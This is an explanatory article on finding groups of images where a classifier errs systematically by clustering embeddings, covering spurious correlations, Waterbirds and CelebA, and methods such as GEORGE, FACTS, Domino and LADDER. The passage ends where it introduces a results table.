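# Clustering image embeddings to find groups where a classifier makes the same errors

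## Error groups, spurious correlations and why errors may cluster

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the mistakes are scattered over odd or blurry images with nothing in common or concentrated in one kind of image. If nobody has labelled that kind of image as a group, the concentration won't be visible in the results. Clustering image embeddings is a family of methods for finding such groups without group labels. These methods turn each image into a vector, cluster vectors that are close together, and look for clusters with low accuracy.

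In a common example from medicine, networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learn to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how these networks then often make errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapsed lung could be fatal.

### What counts as an error group

An *embedding* is the vector a neural network uses to represent an image. Most methods take it from the layer just before the output, which has 2,048 values in ResNet-50, a standard image network. Images that the network treats alike tend to have vectors that are close together. A *cluster* is a set of vectors that an algorithm groups because of this closeness. A cluster may not match anything a person would name, and the model may classify its images well.

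An *error group* is a set of similar images on which a model errs often and in the same way; other names for it are "error slice", "blindspot" and "failure mode". To pin down "often", *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on auditing medical classifiers, compares images of one class with and without some attribute:

$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

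Here $e$ is the error rate and $S_{y,\text{attr}}$ is the set of images with true label $y$ that have the attribute. The class is held fixed because otherwise a class that is hard throughout would be mistaken for an error group. The minimum difference that counts is a judgement call. Eyuboglu and colleagues let the threshold depend on the application and use ten percentage points of accuracy in their own experiments.

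Images in a group are misclassified in the same way when they receive the same wrong label. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measures this with misprediction coherence, $1 - H(p)/\log L$, where $p$ is the distribution of predicted labels among a group's misclassified images, $H$ is its entropy and $L$ is the number of labels. If all the errors go to one wrong label, the score is 1. With ten labels, errors split evenly between two wrong labels score 0.70, and errors spread evenly over nine score about 0.05. In a task with two labels, all errors within a true class share the same wrong label. For example, a misclassified waterbird can only be labelled a landbird.

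Random errors lack the shared trait, the shared direction or both. They still end up in clusters because a clustering algorithm assigns every image to one. Konforti and colleagues warn that some of the groups such methods return reflect noisy failures rather than a systematic fault.

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported cases of real error groups and identified three causes: the group is rare in the training data, the label correlates with something else in the picture, or the group's labels are wrong unusually often. In the last case, the annotators may be at fault. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) adds groups that are inherently hard because they look like another class, a problem that relabelling and reweighting cannot fix.

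Spurious correlations have received the most attention. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not define the label. Images in which the link is broken form a *bias-conflicting group*, and a model that relies on the link tends to misclassify them in the same way.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset used throughout this literature. Its images show photographed birds cut out of their original backgrounds and pasted onto new ones. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of forest, so the background predicts the label very well without defining it. The bias-conflicting groups are waterbirds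 on land and landbirds on water.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with annotated attributes. The usual task is to classify whether the hair is blond, and gender is the spurious attribute because only 6% of the blond faces are male. This imbalance was already in the collection and was not created by editing the images.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on both datasets in the standard way, by minimising the average loss over the training images. Their 2019 results still illustrate the problem clearly.

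| | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Smallest group | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,387 blond men |
| Average test accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Worst-group test accuracy | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group training accuracy | 100.0% | 99.9% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, calls it the most common measure of robustness to them, where each group contains the examples that share a label and a spurious attribute.

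The same network can have 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% accuracy on its worst group because the average, $\sum_g p_g\,\text{Acc}_g$, weights each group's accuracy by its share of the data, $p_g$. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's. A network that misclassified every image in one of these groups would lose about one point of average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues had to balance the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets to get enough rare images to measure accuracy on them. They then reweighted the average to the training proportions.

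Correcting the errors in such a group also does little to lower the average loss, which ordinary training minimises. Sohoni and colleagues construct a family of toy datasets in which each of two classes has one common and one rare subgroup. As the share $\alpha$ of the rare subgroups approaches zero, the worst-group accuracy of a regularised linear classifier trained on average loss falls in proportion to $\alpha$, while that of a classifier trained on the worst group's loss stays within order $\alpha$ of 100%.

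*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still describes reliance on spurious features as quite common across machine learning benchmarks. These features include image textures, background artefacts and clinical shortcuts. Waterbirds and CelebA are easy cases for a method that has to find groups, because each has one well-known, annotated spurious attribute. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends the search for error groups to object detection and segmentation, classes both datasets among benchmarks of "simplified spurious correlations".

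### The procedure

Methods differ in nearly every detail, but most follow the same order:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images, preferably ones it did not train on, and embed the same images.
2. Cluster the embeddings, often within each class separately.
3. Compute the accuracy in each cluster.
4. Look at the images in the worst clusters.
5. State a hypothesis about what they share, such as "waterbirds in front of trees".
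6. Test the hypothesis on images that played no part in forming it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (September 2026) automates looking at the clusters and naming them, though the names are still hypotheses. It embeds the test images with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, and subtracts the class mean from each embedding to shift the representation away from the main object and towards its surroundings. After reducing the number of dimensions and clustering, it gives a collage of each cluster's images to a generative vision-language model, which describes the cluster in five words, the most important first.

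The last step, testing whether the suspected trait causes the errors, is the easiest to skip, but it is needed because some clusters will have high error rates by chance. If a classifier is 95% accurate and makes its errors at random, a cluster of 20 images will contain three or more errors about 7.5% of the time. Among 50 such clusters, three or four would be expected to have an accuracy of 85% or less, and a person who looks at 20 images for long enough will usually find something they share. A proper test gathers new images of the same class with and without the suspected trait and compares the error rates. A better test changes only the trait, for example by pasting the same bird onto a different background.

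### Measuring a model or retraining it

Some users only want to measure where a model fails. A hospital that knows its model fails on X-rays without drains can decide not to rely on it for those images, or can collect more of them. Others use the groups in training, most often through *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Group DRO trains a network to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. It needs a group label for every training image, and cluster membership can serve as that label.

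With the true group labels and careful tuning, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.0 points. The tuning was essential, since group DRO gained nothing on CelebA under standard settings. A large network fits practically every training image, so no group has a high training loss left to reduce. Strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights, or stopping training early) prevents this.

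Clustering never produces perfect groups, and one of their side experiments tested imperfect ones. They replaced the gender attribute in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training under a similarly strong penalty. Roughly correct groups can therefore give most of the improvement, although a cluster may match the relevant attribute much less closely than lipstick matches gender.

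### Why errors should be separable

All of this assumes that the images in an error group occupy a particular region of the embedding space. Sohoni and colleagues argue that, to some extent, they must. Their algorithm, GEORGE, clusters a model's features and then retrains with group DRO.

Two groups of images can have the same true label, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The network's prediction for an image depends only on the features it computes from that image. If the two groups had the same distribution in feature space, the network would predict "waterbird" equally often for both, so its accuracy on them would be equal. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the groups have different feature distributions.

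The accuracy gap between two groups also sets a minimum distance between their distributions in feature space. Let $R$ be the region where the network predicts "waterbird". The accuracy on each group is the share of the group that falls in $R$, so the probabilities that the two distributions give to $R$ differ by exactly the accuracy gap. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest such difference over all regions, so it is at least as large as the gap. Sohoni and colleagues work through a case with two equally large groups and accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. The first group makes up 60% of the correctly classified images, and the second makes up 80% of the misclassified ones. Guessing an image's group only from whether the network classified it correctly succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

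This is only a modest separation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses "separable" for subgroups that overlap so little that one can tell from the input which subgroup it belongs to. An accuracy gap of 30 points does not imply this. The equal group sizes in the example also make the separation look larger. If the accuracies stay at 0.9 and 0.6 but the weaker group makes up 5% of the class, as waterbirds on land do, it supplies only 17% of the errors.

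There is some evidence that a network that relies on a spurious attribute also tends to encode it in its features, where a clustering algorithm might find it, although it doesn't have to. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) trained networks on handwritten digits with colour as the spurious attribute, and found that worst-group accuracy was higher when the features carried much information about the class and little about the colour. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports across three datasets that accuracy drops more on subgroups missing from the training data when those subgroups lie further from the rest in the model's representation. This support is indirect, because the subgroups did not involve spurious correlations.

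### Where the argument stops

A clustering algorithm may miss a group even when the group is separable. The accuracy gap guarantees a difference across the decision boundary, but that may be only one direction among 2,048. An algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, measures distance over all directions, and pose or lighting may account for far more of the distance between two images than the feature that causes the errors. Small groups are even harder to find. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard algorithms missed them even when they were well separated. On CelebA, their network scored 40.3% on blond men and 95.7% overall, yet the training-set cluster that best matched blond men was only about 14% blond men.

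That comparison mixes test accuracy with training images. A network that fits its training set perfectly has no accuracy gap on those images, as the last row of the table above shows. For such a network, the argument applies only to held-out images, where the gap appears.

The network's design also affects how clearly groups separate. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) plots the features of two small networks trained to tell digits below five from the rest. The individual digits form well-separated clumps in the features of the convolutional network, but not in those of the simpler fully connected network.

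The most important limit of the separability argument is that it applies only to the classifier's own features, because it relies on the prediction being a function of the features. Two groups on which the classifier's accuracy differs must differ as images, so some embedding will separate them, but a given outside network may give them overlapping embeddings. An outside network may also separate them better than the classifier's own features do, since it can keep distinctions that the classifier's training blurred. Sohoni and colleagues saw both outcomes when they replaced the classifier's features with embeddings from a network pretrained on a large general image collection. The new clusters matched blond men far better on CelebA, but on the other three datasets the retrained models did better with groups from the classifier's own features. *Beyond Benchmarks* clusters outside embeddings,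 so the argument doesn't guarantee that it will find a given error group, and only experiments can show whether it does.

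## Which embedding to cluster

The embedding determines which traits affect the distances between images, and so which error groups clustering can find. The four main sources of embeddings are the classifier's own penultimate layer, a network pretrained on a large general image collection, a joint image-text model, and a second classifier trained to exaggerate the bias of the first.

### What each embedding makes visible

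If a bird classifier relies on the background, the background must affect its penultimate layer. But training doesn't push the network to preserve differences that don't help predict the labels, so two images that a person could easily tell apart can end up with nearly the same vector.

In a task with two labels, the prediction depends on a single direction in this layer. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$, and $w$ and $b$ for the weights and offset of the output layer. The network predicts one label when

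$$s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

is positive and the other when it is negative. Sohoni and colleagues call an image's position along this direction the *loss component* and sometimes use it as a one-dimensional embedding. Within a class, it orders the images from confidently right to confidently wrong, so clustering it comes close to just picking out the errors. They found this crude method effective on Waterbirds, where a spurious correlation makes rare groups fail far more often than the rest. It can't show what the errors have in common, though. A waterbird in front of trees and a blurry waterbird on a lake may have the same score, and no clustering of scores will then separate them.

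A general pretrained network represents the image without reference to the classifier. Sohoni and colleagues used BiT (Big Transfer), a ResNet-50. Such a network's embedding can keep distinctions that the classifier loses, but most of its 2,048 dimensions may encode differences unrelated to the errors. A hospital that used this embedding to compare three classifiers would get the same clusters for all three, and only the accuracies within the clusters would differ.

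Joint image-text models, of which CLIP is the best known, learn from images paired with captions. Training moves an image and its caption closer together in a shared vector space, so the embeddings tend to reflect the kinds of differences that captions describe. Researchers can also name a cluster by finding the sentences closest to it in this space. For medical images, a general model may not capture the relevant differences, so researchers often use versions trained on X-rays or mammograms with their reports.

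### Reducing the dimensions with UMAP

Many methods reduce the number of dimensions in the embeddings before clustering them, often with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. It then arranges the points in a few dimensions so that linked points lie close together and unlinked points lie apart. Sohoni and colleagues used ten neighbours per point and two output dimensions for their datasets of digits and skin lesions.

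Clustering is faster in two dimensions than in 2,048, and some clustering models are barely usable in the larger space. A Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as drawn from several bell-shaped distributions, needs about 2.1 million numbers to describe the full shape of one cluster in 2,048 dimensions, compared with three numbers in two dimensions. Sohoni and colleagues found that reducing the dimensions with UMAP typically improved their results. With UMAP, clustering the features of their skin-lesion classifier separated images with and without a coloured patch on the skin more than 99% of the time, although they had not given the classifier labels for the patches.

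UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. It sets the scale separately around each point, so a loose scatter of unusual images can look as compact as a dense group. The gap between two clumps is a poor guide to how different their images are, and a continuous range, such as hair from light to dark, can break into pieces that look like separate groups. Very small groups are especially likely to be distorted. If only six images share a trait and UMAP links each image to ten neighbours, some of those neighbours must come from outside the group, and these links pull the six towards the outside images.

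In the experiments, the alternatives to UMAP sometimes worked better. On Waterbirds, the loss component alone gave significantly higher worst-group accuracy after retraining than UMAP, and combining the two made performance worse. With BiT embeddings, clustering the raw vectors generally worked somewhat better than reducing them first.

### The classifier's features against BiT

The clearest comparison of embeddings comes from CelebA, where the error group is blond men. In 2020, Sohoni and colleagues took the cluster that best matched this group and measured its *precision*, the share of its images that show blond men, and its *recall*, the share of all images of blond men that are in the cluster. They also used all the clusters as groups for retraining with group DRO.

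| CelebA | Clusters from the classifier's features | Clusters from BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for blond men | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Recall for blond men | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Original classifier's accuracy on its worst cluster | 56.7% | 33.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy after retraining | 53.7% | 87.3% |
| Average accuracy after retraining | 94.6% | 91.5% |

The training set has 1,387 blond men, so these figures imply that the cluster from the classifier's features had about 8,700 images, about 1,200 of them showing blond men. BiT's cluster had only about 1,000 images, about 940 of them showing blond men. Someone who looked at 20 random images from each cluster would see 18 or 19 blond men in BiT's but only about three in the other, where they could easily miss the pattern.

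The same difference affects retraining. Group DRO responds to a group's average loss, and in the first cluster six images out of seven belong to some other group. BiT's cluster left out almost a third of the blond men, but its average loss mostly reflected the loss on blond men. Retraining with BiT's clusters brought worst-group accuracy within two points of the 89.3% that Sohoni and colleagues got with the true group labels. BiT's clusters also gave a better estimate of the classifier's accuracy on blond men before retraining, whose true value was 40.3%.

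The order was reversed on Waterbirds, the digits and the skin lesions, where BiT's clusters matched the poorly performing groups less well than clusters from the classifier's features did, and the retrained models did worse. The difference was clearest on the digits, where eights are the rare group in the class of digits from five to nine. Clustering the classifier's features produced a cluster with a precision of at least 0.54 and a recall of at least 0.74 for eights in 80% of runs, while clustering BiT's embeddings never put the eights in a separate cluster.

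An embedding may work when the trait that defines the error group accounts for much of the distance between images of the same class, which would explain both results. Gender greatly affects how a face looks in a photograph, and BiT's clusters separated men from women in the non-blond class with about 95% accuracy. Pretraining on general images is much less likely to produce an embedding that separates handwritten eights from sixes and nines. Sohoni and colleagues also suggest that the other three tasks needed task-specific information that only the trained classifier had. Waterbirds fits this explanation less well, since a general network should be able to distinguish a forest from a lake. Perhaps species and pose accounted for more of the distance between the bird images than the background did, but the experiment doesn't test that.

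The CelebA comparison also changed more than the embedding. Sohoni and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture model to cluster only the loss component from a strongly regularised classifier, but used k-means to cluster all 2,048 dimensions of the BiT embedding. The loss component is a single score, so it can't distinguish a blond man from a woman with dark blond hair if the classifier's predictions for both are equally uncertain. The low precision of 0.14 therefore doesn't show that the classifier's full penultimate layer lacked information about gender.

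It is also hard to choose between embeddings without group labels. Sohoni and colleagues chose by silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. BiT's clusters scored much lower than those from the classifier's features on every dataset, including CelebA, so choosing by this score would have ruled out the embedding that worked best there. The comparison may have been biased against BiT, because one- or two-dimensional data tends to form tighter clusters than raw data in 2,048 dimensions. A small validation set with group labels would allow a better choice, but only for groups that are already known.

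### Two findings on CelebA that seem to conflict

Two papers from 2024 clustered the full penultimate layer of a hair-colour classifier on CelebA, and they seem to disagree about the result. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, report that k-means clusters have high *purity* for gender, meaning that most images match the most common gender in their cluster. Gender purity was 96.5% with four clusters, 97.3% with eight and 97.8% with sixteen. Purity for hair colour was slightly lower each time, at 95.6%, 97.0% and 97.0%. Le et al. conclude that spurious attributes cause clusters to form in the network's features.

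O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, found no meaningful k-means clusters that reflected a spurious pattern when they clustered the whole dataset. In a UMAP plot of all the images, the majority groups largely hid the rare ones.

The training data explains much of the difference. Le and colleagues list 74,560 training images, fewer than half the usual number, and very few of them show non-blond women. O'Mahony and colleagues describe a training set with the usual proportions.

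| | Le and colleagues | O'Mahony and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 2.1% | 44% |
| Non-blond men | 71.7% | 41% |
| Blond women | 24.7% | 14% |
| Blond men | 1.5% | 1% |
| Gender purity of a perfect split by hair colour | 96.4% | 58% |

The last row follows from the others. In the smaller set, nearly everyone with blond hair is a woman and nearly everyone else is a man, so clusters that split perfectly by hair colour or gender and ignored the other attribute would still have a purity of 96.4% for the ignored one. The reported values are close to 97% for both attributes, so they can't show which one the clusters followed.

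This assumes that Le and colleagues measured purity on the set they list. Another passage gives 44% for blond women and 14% for non-blond women, which looks like the usual proportions with the two groups swapped. With those figures, a split by hair colour alone would have a gender purity of 85%, and the reported purity would be stronger evidence. But Le and colleagues cite the counts from their breakdown when discussing the classifier's errors, so the smaller set is more likely.

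Purity is also a weak test for small groups. Blond men make up 1.5% of the listed images, so they could all be in clusters dominated by women and lower gender purity by only 1.5 points. Le and colleagues look for images whose label differs from the one shared by at least 90% of their cluster, such as a blond man among non-blond men, so their method doesn't need a cluster of blond men. Pruning and fine-tuning the network on a balanced set that includes these images raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 49.7% to 89.7%.

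O'Mahony and colleagues instead tested whether a person could recognise a spurious pattern in the clusters. Their clusters passed this test after they narrowed the set of images. They kept only images whose *logit* (the raw score for a class) was near zero, meaning the classifier was unsure. They then removed images whose label conflicted with a vision-language model's output and clustered the rest by their penultimate-layer features, increasing the number of clusters until a pattern emerged. With three clusters, one contained images of hair between brown and blond, another contained unusual images with problems such as poor lighting, and the third contained blond people with masculine features.

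The result suggests that the features contained information about gender but that the well-classified majority had obscured it. It also shows that the classifier's score is more useful for selecting doubtful images than for clustering directly. Among the selected images, the remaining directions can then separate blond men from images that are merely ambiguous. Retraining the output layer with the selected clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5%, although a person had to look at the clusters and recognise the pattern.

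### Exaggerating the bias first

Filtering works around a classifier that has learned both the bird and the background. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, instead train a second classifier that learns mainly the background. They do this with strong *weight decay*, a penalty on the size of the network's weights:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(h_W(x), y)\right] + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2$$

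Here $h_W$ is the network with weights $W$, $L$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, a large network can learn the background and then memorise the few birds whose background doesn't match their class. A strong penalty discourages memorising, so the network learns a simple rule that works for most images. The method assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the real one, so this rule should use the background. Waterbirds on land then stay misclassified even in the training set. The training batches contain equal numbers from each class, because otherwise the network might predict only the most common class.

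The penalty must be strong enough to change the bias but weak enough that the network can still learn. Yenamandra and colleagues choose $\lambda$ without group labels, using the probability that the network gives to each image's correct label. For each value of $\lambda$, they take the version of the network with the highest training accuracy. They then keep the value for which the probability of the correct label varies most within the classes. A strongly biased network gives some images of a class a probability near one and others a probability near zero, so the variance is high.

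They tested the method on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. They built a task with six classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim lighting, and tied each context to one class. Each class therefore has five bias-conflicting groups, or 30 in all. With the strongest correlation, 95%, the biased network's training accuracy was 23 points higher on images that followed the correlation than on those that broke it. For an ordinarily trained network, the difference was 0.1 points.

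FACTS then clusters the images of each class using both the biased network's logits and the CLIP embeddings. The paper compares this method with Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, which clusters CLIP embeddings together with the labels and predictions of an ordinary classifier. It scores both methods by precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the true group.

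| Precision at 10 | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% correlation | NICO++, 90% | NICO++, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The methods performed equally on the two easy datasets, and FACTS did more than twice as well on the harder one. Most of its advantage came from the logits. At 95% correlation, CLIP embeddings alone scored 0.38, the biased network's logits alone 0.58, and the two together 0.62. When Yenamandra and colleagues replaced the logits with only the predicted label, the combined score fell to 0.38.

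The design of the NICO++ task probably helps here. Each context is paired with one class, so a network that relies on context will give a bird on water a high score for the class paired with water. The six logits therefore come close to showing which of the six contexts an image has. An error group whose shared trait isn't paired with a class would be less distinct in the logits.

None of the variants in that test used the logits of an ordinary network, so the test doesn't separate the effect of exaggerating the bias from the effect of using six scores instead of one label. In a separate test that does isolate the bias, Yenamandra and colleagues ranked the training images by how little probability the network gave to the correct label, and measured how well this put bias-conflicting images first. Average precision, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.31 with the biased network and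 0.14 with an ordinary one. Exaggerating the bias helps, though 0.31 is far from a clean separation. The discovered groups were also incomplete. At 95% correlation, they recovered on average 34% of the images in each true group, compared with 15% for Domino.

The clusters show where the second, deliberately biased network fails, and the classifier in use may handle some of those images correctly. Yenamandra and colleagues consider this difference useful, because an ordinary network may have memorised the rare images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. An audit still has to measure the original classifier's accuracy in each cluster. The method looks only for spurious correlations, so it isn't designed to find groups that fail because of wrong labels, and it assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute.

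### Projecting the classifier's features into an image-text space

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) criticizes FACTS for requiring a special form of training, and seeks a method that works on any finished classifier. It also criticizes both FACTS and Domino for using CLIP embeddings. CLIP computes its vector from the image alone, so two images can lie close together in its space even if the classifier represents them very differently. *LADDER* argues that clustering in this space often produces incoherent groups. This objection applies to only part of what these methods cluster, since Domino adds the classifier's predictions and FACTS adds the biased network's logits.

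LADDER keeps the image-text space but fills it with the classifier's own features. It learns a projection $\pi$ that maps the classifier's features $\phi(x)$ to the vector that the image-text model would give the same image. Within one class, it then takes the difference between the average projected vectors of correctly classified and misclassified images:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(\phi(x)) \mid \text{correct}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(\phi(x)) \mid \text{misclassified}\right]$$

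This difference should point towards features that the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. Because the space also contains text, LADDER can search a collection of captions or medical reports for the sentences that best match $\Delta$. For the waterbird class, it retrieved descriptions of a seagull on a dock with boats behind it and a duck swimming in the ocean. These suggest that the classifier relies on water.

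A large language model reads the retrieved sentences and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. LADDER scores each image by how well its projected vector matches a proposed attribute and collects the low-scoring images. If their error rate is at least ten percentage points higher than that of the whole class, LADDER reports them as an error group.

The projection partly answers the objection. Two images with identical classifier features always get identical projected vectors, so LADDER can't form a group from distinctions the classifier doesn't make. But the projection may lose distinctions the classifier does make if the image-text model has no matching direction. Section 1's argument that a difference in accuracy implies a difference in features therefore holds for the classifier's features but may not hold for the projected vectors. The choice of image-text model therefore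 matters, and Ghosh and colleagues use specialised models for chest X-rays and mammograms.

LADDER reports precision at 10 about 50% better than Domino and FACTS on medical images. This result doesn't show which embedding is best to cluster, because LADDER changes the vectors and also replaces clustering with hypotheses that a language model generates from relevant captions or reports. A fair test of the projection would run the same clustering algorithm on the CLIP embeddings and on the projected features.

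*Beyond Benchmarks* uses only outside embeddings and subtracts the class mean from each one. This can bring together images of different classes, such as a waterbird and a landbird that both appear in front of trees. Within a single class, the subtraction shifts every vector by the same amount, so the Euclidean distances between them don't change, and running k-means on each class separately will give the same clusters with or without it.

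## Over-clustering to catch small groups

Even when an embedding separates an error group from other images, the clustering algorithm may not give the group a cluster of its own. Suppose a class has 1,000 test images. The classifier gets 97% of 950 ordinary images right but only 40% of the other 50, which share some trait, so its average accuracy is 94.2%. If an algorithm makes two clusters of 500 and all 50 difficult images fall in one of them, the accuracy in that cluster is

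$$\frac{450 \times 0.97 + 50 \times 0.40}{500} = 91.3\%$$

The classifier's accuracy on the other cluster is 97%. A gap of under six points wouldn't alarm many people, and looking through the weaker cluster wouldn't help much because nine in ten of its images are ordinary. If the 50 images were split evenly between the two clusters, accuracy would be 94.2% on both, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the group. On a cluster of only those 50 images, accuracy would be 40%.

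The usual remedy is *over-clustering*, which means using more clusters than the expected number of groups so that small groups get their own clusters.

### Why a large group absorbs a small one

K-means places its centres to minimise the sum of squared distances between the images and their nearest centres. Because the sum runs over all images, a slight improvement for many of them can outweigh a large improvement for a few. In the example, let $d$ be the distance between the centre of the 50 difficult images and the centre of the other 950. Suppose that all 1,000 images also vary in some unrelated way, such as pose, and that this variation is bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two clusters can follow either the groups or the pose:

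- Splitting by group lowers the sum by $\frac{950 \times 50}{1000}\,d^2 = 47.5\,d^2$.
- Splitting by pose lowers it by $1000 \times \frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma^2 \approx 637\,\sigma^2$.

The pose split has the lower k-means objective whenever $d$ is less than about $3.7\sigma$. With two groups of 500, the threshold would be only $1.6\sigma$. Below the threshold, k-means will cut across both groups even if they don't overlap, which can happen when the images in each group vary little in the direction that separates the groups.

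Researchers call this pull towards clusters of similar size the "uniform effect". *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition that credits the finding to Xiong and colleagues, describes how the centres of small clusters gradually move into the area occupied by the large one. In *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021), k-means was only 73% accurate on 3,000 points in two dimensions, although the points formed three visibly distinct groups of 2,000, 500 and 500. *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) simulates three clusters in 1,000 dimensions, keeping the separation between them fixed and changing only how balanced their sizes are. K-means made more mistakes as the sizes became less balanced.

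A Gaussian mixture model lets clusters differ in size and shape, so it has less of this bias. But it maximises the log-likelihood of the data, which is also a sum over images. The embeddings of a large group are rarely exactly Gaussian, so fitting a second Gaussian to them usually improves the fit. If this adds 0.1 to the log-likelihood of each of the 950 ordinary images, the total gain is 95. A Gaussian for the 50 difficult images would have to add 1.9 per image to match that. Sohoni and colleagues inspected their clusters and found that both algorithms often missed small groups, which is consistent with this explanation.

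As the number of clusters grows, splitting the large group again eventually improves the clustering less than separating out the small group. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows this on a dataset with one large and two small groups. K-means with three clusters, the true number, failed to find the small groups. With six clusters, it found both and split the large group into four pure clusters. If all clusters were equally large, isolating 50 images out of 1,000 would take about 20 clusters.

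### The silhouette score

Someone still has to decide how many clusters to ask for and which of the extra ones to believe. The most common aid is the *silhouette score*, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987. For image $i$, let $a(i)$ be the mean distance to the other images in its cluster and $b(i)$ the mean distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

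The score lies between −1 and 1. An image with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.6, and a negative score means the image is closer on average to another cluster than to its own.

To choose the number of clusters $k$, most people run the algorithm with several values and keep the value with the highest average score. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) does this for embedding spaces with six values from 3 to 100, and *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026) does it for medical scans after reducing their embeddings to two dimensions. A high score means that the clusters are compact and far apart, but the score uses neither group labels nor the classifier's errors, so the clusters may be unrelated to where the classifier fails.

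### GEORGE step by step

GEORGE, the algorithm by Sohoni and colleagues, uses the silhouette score twice, once to choose $k$ and once to decide which small clusters to keep:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and compute its penultimate-layer features for the training images.
2. Reduce the features to two dimensions with UMAP, or to one dimension with the loss component.
3. Within each class, fit Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 clusters and keep the number with the highest average silhouette score.
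4. Split each of these clusters into five sub-clusters.
5. Make a sub-cluster a cluster in its own right if it has a higher silhouette score than the same images had before the split, and if it contains more than a small minimum number of images. Leave the images of all other sub-clusters in the original cluster.
6. Retrain with group DRO, using the final clusters as groups. Among the versions of the network saved during training, choose the one with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

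Step 5 undoes doubtful splits but keeps every image. Suppose a tight clump makes up 5% of a cluster, and its images are on average 1 unit from each other, 6 from the rest of the cluster and 8 from the next cluster. Before the split, their mean distance to their own cluster is 5.75, so they score 0.28. As a separate sub-cluster they score 0.83, so GEORGE keeps the split. Now suppose the split cuts an evenly filled cluster arbitrarily, and the images in one slice are on average 2 units from each other, 3 from the neighbouring slice, 3.5 from the cluster as a whole and 8 from the next cluster. The split lowers their score from 0.56 to 0.33, so GEORGE undoes it.

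The procedure takes little computing time. On CelebA, clustering took 17 minutes, compared with 177 for training the first classifier. Some of its choices are hard to justify in advance. Sohoni and colleagues chose the factor of five by looking at the resulting clusters, though without using the true groups. One NeurIPS conference reviewer of their paper called the clustering step "somewhat intricate" and found it unclear how well the method would work if that step were changed.

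On Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues used the loss component, which is an image's position along the direction that decides the prediction. They computed it from a classifier trained with a strong penalty on its weights, because this pushes images further apart along that direction. They skipped steps 4 and 5 for these datasets, because over-clustering points on a line tended to create strange splits within an interval.

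Only the experiments on the digits and the skin lesions, which used UMAP, tested over-clustering, so the standard GEORGE results on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two best-known datasets, don't show whether it works.

### How well the clusters matched the groups

For each poorly classified group, Sohoni and colleagues looked for the cluster that matched it best. They repeated the clustering with several separately trained classifiers. The last column gives the share of these runs in which at least one cluster reached the precision and recall shown.

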